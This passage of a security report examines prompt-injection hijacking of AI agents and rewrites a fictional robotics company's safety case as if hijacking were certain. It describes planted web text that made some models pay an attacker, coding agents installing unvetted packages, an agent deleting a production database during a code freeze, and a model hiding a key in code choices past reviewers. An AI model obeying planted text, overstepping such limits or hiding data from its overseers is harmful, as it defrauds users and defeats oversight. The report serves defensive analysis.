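| Changed connectors | The description somebody reviewed is still in use | Limited tools, by blocking changes until somebody reviews them | Review work and slower updates |
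| Backdoored model | The weights are sound | Limited tools and a sandbox, which reduce the damage. Separation and labels trust the planner | Fewer tasks the agent can do |
| Emails and invitations that hijack browser agents | Text from strangers cannot direct the agent | Separation or labels | Tasks that depend on what a page or email asks for |
| Kiro's configuration | An edit cannot change the agent's own permissions | Limited tools, by denying access to the settings, or labels that block the edit after an untrusted read | Developers edit the settings themselves |
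| Cursor's confirmation box | People can see what they approve | Limited tools, by not allowing installations from links | Slower installation |

Limited tools help in nearly every row because they don't depend on knowing who made a request. Separation and labels do depend on that, so they fail when the software records the wrong author. For the forged click, checking that a person clicked is a better fix than any of the three designs. It would have almost no effect on the product and would leave all nine tasks available.

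### Attacks outside the laboratory

Besides demonstrations, there is some evidence of what attackers have tried in practice. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that "Summarize with AI" buttons were being used to plant promotional material in assistants' memories. According to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, Microsoft's researchers examined 60 days of AI-related links from email traffic and found more than 50 distinct examples from 31 real companies in 14 industries.

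These attackers wanted assistants to recommend their products. A monitor on tool calls can't block a biased answer, and labels may not help either if the link fills in the request as though the user had typed it. The count covers only attempts that Microsoft found in links, so it doesn't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the text, or how many recommendations changed.

Other attackers wanted money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security firm Zscaler. In one, a website posing as software documentation told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, with the payment going to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative version. Both sites used search-engine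 tricks to make agents more likely to find them.

Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, running it on 26 models. Four models made the fraudulent payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the false DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model did when it had the real site to compare. This fits the finding by Seip and colleagues that checking a value against an independent source can make a task safe again.

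Four out of 26 is about 15%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of real agents that would pay. It counts a model with a thousand users the same as one with a hundred million, and Zscaler chose the agent, its instructions and its access to a wallet. A different setup could give a very different number, as with the laboratory success rates. Mascellino doesn't say how many real agents visited the sites or paid.

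Many spending limits would allow the $3 payment. If 10,000 agents each paid once, the attacker would collect $30,000, and no victim would have much reason to investigate. Removing the wallet is a better protection here than a spending limit, and it doesn't hinder a coding agent that never needs to buy anything.

Such attempts may become more common. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for attacking agents this way.

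The clearest evidence of successful hijacking outside a laboratory comes from a research experiment. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes researchers who looked at files that named software packages nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server. A few dozen more machines followed, at other large companies and at startups. According to the records, coding agents including Claude and Codex were involved in the installations.

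Each contact is stronger evidence than a detected attempt because it proves that a machine inside a real company ran a stranger's code. An attacker could have put any code in those packages. A monitor that allowed only approved packages would have blocked the installations, but developers would have to wait for approval whenever they needed a new package.

Even this experiment doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents came across the names and didn't install the packages. Thirty installations could be most of 40 encounters or a tiny share of 40,000. The experiment does show that coding agents at some companies install packages that nobody there has checked. A safety case that assumes a company's agents install only checked packages needs evidence about that company.

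Most counts of detected attacks also come from firms that sell protection, which have a commercial reason to publish large numbers. These firms can count only what their software recognises, so their figures omit the attacks that nobody noticed, which defenders should worry about most. If detections double in a quarter, attackers may have become twice as active, or the firm may have scanned twice as many pages or improved its detector. The companies that run the agents can better estimate a rate, because they know how many sessions took place and can investigate a sample of them.

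## A coding agent's safety case rewritten with hijacking assumed

A company that deploys an agent usually has to argue for its safety without much help from the model's developer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software.

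Barrett and colleagues first considered reusing a safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 lacks the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its principals don't share. But DeepMind assumed Google's own oversight, and its threshold for severe harm appears to be about $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's. Barrett and colleagues therefore wrote a new case for RobotCorp that includes DeepMind's argument.

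### RobotCorp's claims and evidence

The top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. Barrett and colleagues divide the 1 in 10,000 limit among the possible causes of harm.

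| Cause of harm | Allowance | Where the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate misuse case, outside the project |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Another separate case, outside the project |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Worked out in detail |

RobotCorp has three defences against scheming that reaches people through the robots' code. The first is DeepMind's argument that the model can't scheme well enough, which Barrett and colleagues expect to drop. The second is physical: the robots have hard limits that no software can override, and the agent can't change safety-critical settings. The third is oversight of the code before it goes into the product. Every change has to match an approved request, several different tools check it, and two people review any change that affects safety. A further analysis looks for exploits spread across several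 changes.

The oversight claim assumes an adversary who writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows the whole review process. The evidence would be the share of planted malicious changes that RobotCorp catches, but nobody has measured it yet. Barrett and colleagues therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for the controls and tests.

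They list 18 defeaters. Two of the most serious are that the agent may act faster than its overseers can respond, and that the oversight controls may share a weakness. Nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 figure. The draft also assigns the entire allowance for scheming to harm through product code, which leaves none for harm through RobotCorp's own systems, such as an agent taking company money to pay for computing.

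### Where a hijacked agent would fit

Barrett and colleagues never mention prompt injection, and a hijacked agent doesn't fit clearly into any one of their branches. The attacker is a malicious human, which suggests the misuse case, but nobody has written that case. The agent also meets RobotCorp's definition of scheming, because it covertly pursues an objective the company doesn't share. Barrett and colleagues assign a scenario with several causes to the branch of its dominant cause, but they record as a defeater that they haven't tested this rule on mixed cases.

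They came close to the problem when they compared their case with British government guidance on insider threats and found that they had not considered an AI that gives an outside attacker access to RobotCorp's systems. In a real project, they write, this omission might mean the team had chosen the wrong risks to study.

Much of the case would still apply to a hijacked agent. A physical limit works the same way whatever caused the bad code, and the oversight claim already assumes a hostile author. DeepMind's argument would help less, because an attacker can do the planning for the model.

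### The rewritten argument

The rewritten case below and its numbers are this report's own. The case sets the probability that an attack hijacks the agent to one, so the controls alone have to keep the risk within RobotCorp's limit.

The new case also treats the agent as hostile from the first step of every session. RobotCorp then no longer has to divide harm by cause, because the same limits have to contain a hijacked agent, a scheming one and one that makes a bad mistake. The untested rule for mixed cases disappears too. Four claims replace those about the model's abilities and goals:

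1. Ordinary code outside the model checks every action before it takes effect.
2. The worst sequence of actions that these checks permit does no more than a stated amount of harm.
3. No secret that the agent can reach can leave the company.
4. RobotCorp notices damage and undoes it within a stated time.

If each claim has at most a 1 in 40,000 chance of being false, the chance that any of them is false is at most 1 in 10,000, even if they tend to fail together. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of this kind to combine safety layers. Justifying the individual figures is harder. No test can show that a list of the agent's tools has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being incomplete, so RobotCorp would have to rely on proofs, inspection and judgement.

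In return, the argument still holds when the model changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that suppliers can update a model without the system owner's control, which undermines a safety case that assumes a fixed system. None of the four claims is about the model, so only changes to the tools, the checks or the deployment would require new evidence.

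### Every action is checked outside the model

To support the first claim, RobotCorp needs a complete list of the ways its agent can affect anything and a test showing that each one goes through the monitor. Huang (2026) adds in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* that the facts the monitor checked must still hold when the call runs.

A monitor that can only block actions can't make the agent test every repair. But RobotCorp can often turn a requirement like this into a prohibition by refusing to merge any repair until a separate program has tested it.

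A complete list is hard to make for a coding agent because its main tool runs programs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. Anyone who approves the command also approves whatever code the script contains, so the checks must cover the files, network connections and passwords that a running program can reach. The code the agent writes will also run later on build servers and robots, which need their own limits.

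A confirmation step doesn't count as an outside check if the agent can complete it by itself. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes such a step at the broker tastytrade. To place an order, an agent requests a trial run, receives a token and submits the token with the real order. The token confirms only that the two requests match, and a hijacked agent can make both.

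The strongest defeater is that a check may exist and still do nothing. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which presents a system with provable spending limits, reports such a defect in its own software. Everything an operator could inspect looked correct, and the researchers found the fault only after they had proved their results. They would have found it earlier by asking which test would fail if the enforcement were deleted. RobotCorp can remove its rules one at a time from a copy of the system and check that each removal triggers an alarm or a test failure.

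Some rules have no technical enforcement, so an agent can break them without first disabling a safeguard. In July 2025, an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, although it had received and acknowledged the instruction not to touch production. Nothing in the software enforced the freeze. RobotCorp's draft has the same weakness, because only company policy keeps the agent out of the safety case and the review process.

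### The worst permitted sequence has bounded harm

Let S be the set of all action sequences that the monitor permits, and let loss(s) be the harm done by a sequence s. The second claim is that

loss(s) ≤ B for every s in S,

where B is a figure that RobotCorp has decided it can bear.

Checking each action separately does not establish this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Text planted in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the raw invoice data into the report and then ask to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

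A limit on the size of an action can also fail to limit the loss. Wang and Saxena studied agents that trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. In one common trade, the agent sells an option and buys another as protection, so it can lose at most $400 per contract. If an attacker persuades it to leave out the protection, it can lose $9,900 on the same bet on the share price. Some unprotected options have no maximum loss. Of the 26 systems they examined, 13 could incur unlimited losses. Among the 22 that could place orders, only four calculated and enforced a maximum loss beforehand.

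The evidence for this claim is a worst-case loss for each permitted action, an account of how the losses combine, and a running total that the monitor updates before each action. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a formal version. Every resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and an agent can use a resource only if the resource's score fits within the agent's remaining budget. An agent that delegates work passes on the amount already used, so the second agent can never reach more than the first.

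The strongest defeater is a loss figure that is too low. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a group of purchasing agents that share one risk budget. When the system counted each purchase at half its true risk, actual losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, and the system's accounts showed nothing wrong. Counting each purchase at four times its true risk was safe but blocked 95% of the proposed spending. RobotCorp should err towards overestimating risk, because it would notice an overestimate quickly and might never notice an underestimate.

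The robots' hardware has to limit the harm their code can do, because merged code can do anything the hardware allows. Limits on speed and force reduce the injury from a collision, but they don't stop a laboratory robot from swapping two patients' samples. RobotCorp would have to repeat this analysis for each type of robot and each workplace.

### A worked bound on stolen money

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose RobotCorp's agent can pay for software and computing from a list of n approved suppliers, with a daily limit of c dollars for each. RobotCorp takes at most T days to notice a fraud and stop payments. The limits reset at midnight, so an attack that lasts T days can use T + 1 daily allowances. The most an attacker can make one copy of the agent spend is

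L = n × c × (T + 1).

With five suppliers, a limit of $2,000 and three days to detection, the bound is 5 × $2,000 × 4 = $40,000. The table shows how the bound changes with 50 copies of the agent.

| Copies | Spending limits | Time to stop payments | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its own | 3 days | $40,000 |
| 50 | Separate for each copy | 3 days | $2 million |
| 50 | Separate for each copy | 30 days | $15.5 million |
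| 50 | One set shared by all copies | 30 days | $310,000 |

Only the 30-day case with separate limits exceeds RobotCorp's $10 million threshold. With shared limits, the agents can spend at most $10,000 a day, or $920,000 in 92 days, so this part of the argument would hold even if nobody ever noticed the fraud. With separate limits, they can spend $500,000 a day, so RobotCorp would have to stop them within about three weeks.

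The formula contains no estimate of how often attackers succeed, but it relies on the payment system. If the agent can add suppliers, n and the loss have no maximum. Cloud providers often charge after the customer has used the service, so a limit on payments would come too late, and RobotCorp would also need a limit on usage. The company would also have to count the full cost of a contract on the day the agent signs it, because the payments may continue long after somebody discovers the fraud.

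### Secrets cannot leave

RobotCorp can best support the third claim by giving the agent as few secrets as possible. A separate program can add a password to a request after the monitor approves it, so the model never receives the password. RobotCorp needs a list of any remaining secrets and a proof or test for every route out of the company. Dongol's fence theorem could supply part of the proof if the agent loses its outgoing tools before it reads anything from outside. RobotCorp can also plant fake passwords that trigger an alarm when anyone uses them, though this detects a leak only after it has happened.

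The strongest defeater is that RobotCorp ships the agent's code to customers inside its robots, and the fence theorem doesn't cover text that a hijacked model writes and the company then sends out. The model could hide a 128-bit encryption key in the code by choosing between two equivalent ways of writing each of 128 lines. Reviewers would be very unlikely to notice, because either version of each line is good code.

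RobotCorp therefore has to settle for a narrower claim, that an agent whose code ships never has access to passwords, encryption keys or customer data. The claim can't cover the source code the agent is working on. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their case puts little emphasis on the loss of commercial secrets. A company that could not survive the publication of its source code would have good reason not to use the agent on it.

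### Damage is noticed and undone in time

Regular drills would provide much of the evidence for the fourth claim. Barrett and colleagues propose triggering a real alarm, timing how long it takes to suspend the agent, and checking that RobotCorp has withdrawn every change since the last clean version. They also propose spreading planted exploits across two to five code changes and counting how many further changes go through before somebody detects the exploits. The time limit in the safety case should come from the slowest results, since an attacker will look for damage that is hard to notice.

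A drill that begins with an alarm provides no evidence about attacks that don't trigger one. One of the four security incidents Anthropic disclosed went unnoticed from January to August 2026, more than twice as long as RobotCorp's three-month period.

The strongest defeater is that some damage can't be undone, such as a death or a leaked secret. Suspending the agent also doesn't affect code already in customers' robots. RobotCorp would have to audit that code and perhaps recall the robots.

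Even when the harm is only financial, preventing losses is better than reacting to them. Mohammadi simulated an emergency stop that halts every agent once losses reach a limit. With instant information, losses ended 3% above the limit, but with a delay of 50 time steps they reached 2.2 times the limit. The fourth claim should therefore cover only damage that RobotCorp has practised reversing, and the other three must show that all other damage is prevented.

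### One text can reach every copy

The payment example shows why it matters whether copies of an agent share a limit. People usually estimate risk by assuming that most copies will work normally on any given day, but RobotCorp's copies may all read the same documentation, so one planted text could hijack them all at once. Mohammadi looked for this pattern in public records from AgentDojo, using 35 planted instructions that had each appeared in at least 20 runs with different user tasks. On average, 84% of the runs that shared an instruction produced the same external action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%.

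In Mohammadi's simulation, 50 purchasing agents can each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company can tolerate $250,000 of risk in a day. A warning about rising prices prompts them all to buy. Every order is within its own limit, but the total risk reaches 2.4 times what the company can tolerate, and 48 times with a thousand agents. When the system charges a shared budget before each order, the total stays at about half the company's daily limit.

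The shared budget let through only 14% of the orders placed during the rush, and later orders had to wait until it reset. An attacker could deliberately use up the budget to stop the company's work. For most companies, a day without purchases is better than losing several times what they can afford, but this might not be true for a hospital that needs supplies.

Layers of defence can also fail together. Suppose RobotCorp's code checks miss one dangerous change in 200 and its physical limits fail one time in 200. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 40,000, exactly the allowance for scheming. But the correct calculation, which Bensalem and colleagues use for their layers, is

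P(both fail) = P(checks fail) × P(limits fail | checks failed).

An attacker who knows about both defences will write code that gets past both. The second factor could then be close to one, leaving a risk of nearly 1 in 200. To use the smaller figure, RobotCorp would need tests in which a red team attacks both layers together. Hardware reliability figures aren't enough, because they describe random faults rather than code written to exploit a weakness.

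Pieces of evidence can depend on each other too. Huang found that a monitor and a benchmark's scoring flagged many of the same runs of a telecom agent, but the monitor had learned from the same labels, so their agreement didn't confirm anything. Barrett and colleagues plan to measure whether RobotCorp's checking tools miss the same defects, and they don't count a tool as independent if the agent helped build it. Text that hijacks the agent may also hijack a model that monitors it, so the case cannot count that model as an independent check.

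### People who approve actions

Many companies would meet the first claim by having a person approve each risky action. That person then becomes part of the trusted base, and RobotCorp needs evidence of how well people judge these actions when an attacker has shaped the request.

Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, in four groups of 20 that saw different approval screens. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

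| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

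More information clearly helped, although the difference between the last two screens could be chance. But even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten of them has a 94% chance of getting at least one approved. Requiring approval from two reviewers would cut the rate for a single request to about 6%, which is still far too high for RobotCorp. Even that figure assumes the reviewers make mistakes independently, and two people who read the same misleading request don't.

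Real approvers may well do worse. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, whereas an engineer at RobotCorp might see thousands of safe ones before an attack. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of questions per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

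Letting people write rules in advance does not necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Those who could write their own rules mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. Participants in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions the agent carried out, even though no attacker was trying to deceive them.

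In the rewritten case, human approval counts as a safeguard only where a person can check the request without relying on anything the agent wrote. An engineer can do this by telephoning a known supplier about a new bank account, but not by reading the agent's explanation and clicking "approve". Such checks also have to be rare enough for people to do them properly. Ordinary code is more dependable for everything else. Hossain and colleagues also tested a program that tracks which data went into each file and blocks forbidden actions. It cut the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

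### When to narrow or refuse the deployment

The four claims can't be made for every agent. The case fails if the agent's job requires an action whose worst case is unacceptable, and untrusted text can influence when or how the agent takes that action. Better evidence would not help, because the job itself creates the risk. The company has to remove the action, limit it, or keep untrusted text from influencing it.

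Robinhood's documented order tool doesn't let an agent sell unprotected options, so a hijacked agent can't cause an unlimited loss that way. The restriction is small, since users lose only a few strategies. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers allow agents only trades with a known maximum loss, and enforce that maximum before each order. Neither measure depends on recognising an attacker's text.

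Companies can also withhold tools until a task needs them, as *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes. RobotCorp could remove its agent's payment tool and have a person buy the software instead. This would take a little staff time and make the calculation about stolen money unnecessary.

The robots' code is harder, because writing it is the agent's job. RobotCorp could limit the agent to internal tools and simulations, or to robots that work behind a barrier with nobody nearby. It could also keep outside text away from the agent by giving it only company code and libraries that people have checked. That would stop many attacks, but the agent could no longer read customers' bug reports or look up documentation online, and planted text might still get in through an approved library.

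For robots that work beside people, the safety case depends on what enforces the physical limits. If independent hardware can prevent serious injury whatever the software does, RobotCorp has the basis of a case, although it would still need to show that the hardware withstands deliberately malicious code. RobotCorp should refuse the deployment if the limits are software that the agent can change, because it would then be relying on code reviewers to catch every attack, and no spending cap or recall procedure compensates for a death.

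One could reasonably object that this standard is too strict, because RobotCorp already accepts the risk that somebody could bribe or deceive its human programmers. Lee and colleagues note that safety arguments for AI often rest on this kind of comparison, which requires only that the new system be no worse than the existing one. The comparison would be fair if RobotCorp ran one agent at the speed of one programmer, with the same access and the same review.

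The comparison becomes less fair as the company adds copies. Someone who wants to corrupt 50 programmers has to approach 50 people, any of whom might report the attempt, while a single planted text can reach 50 copies of an agent in an afternoon. RobotCorp could reasonably begin with a few agents under shared limits and add more only after its drills show that it can stop them all at once.
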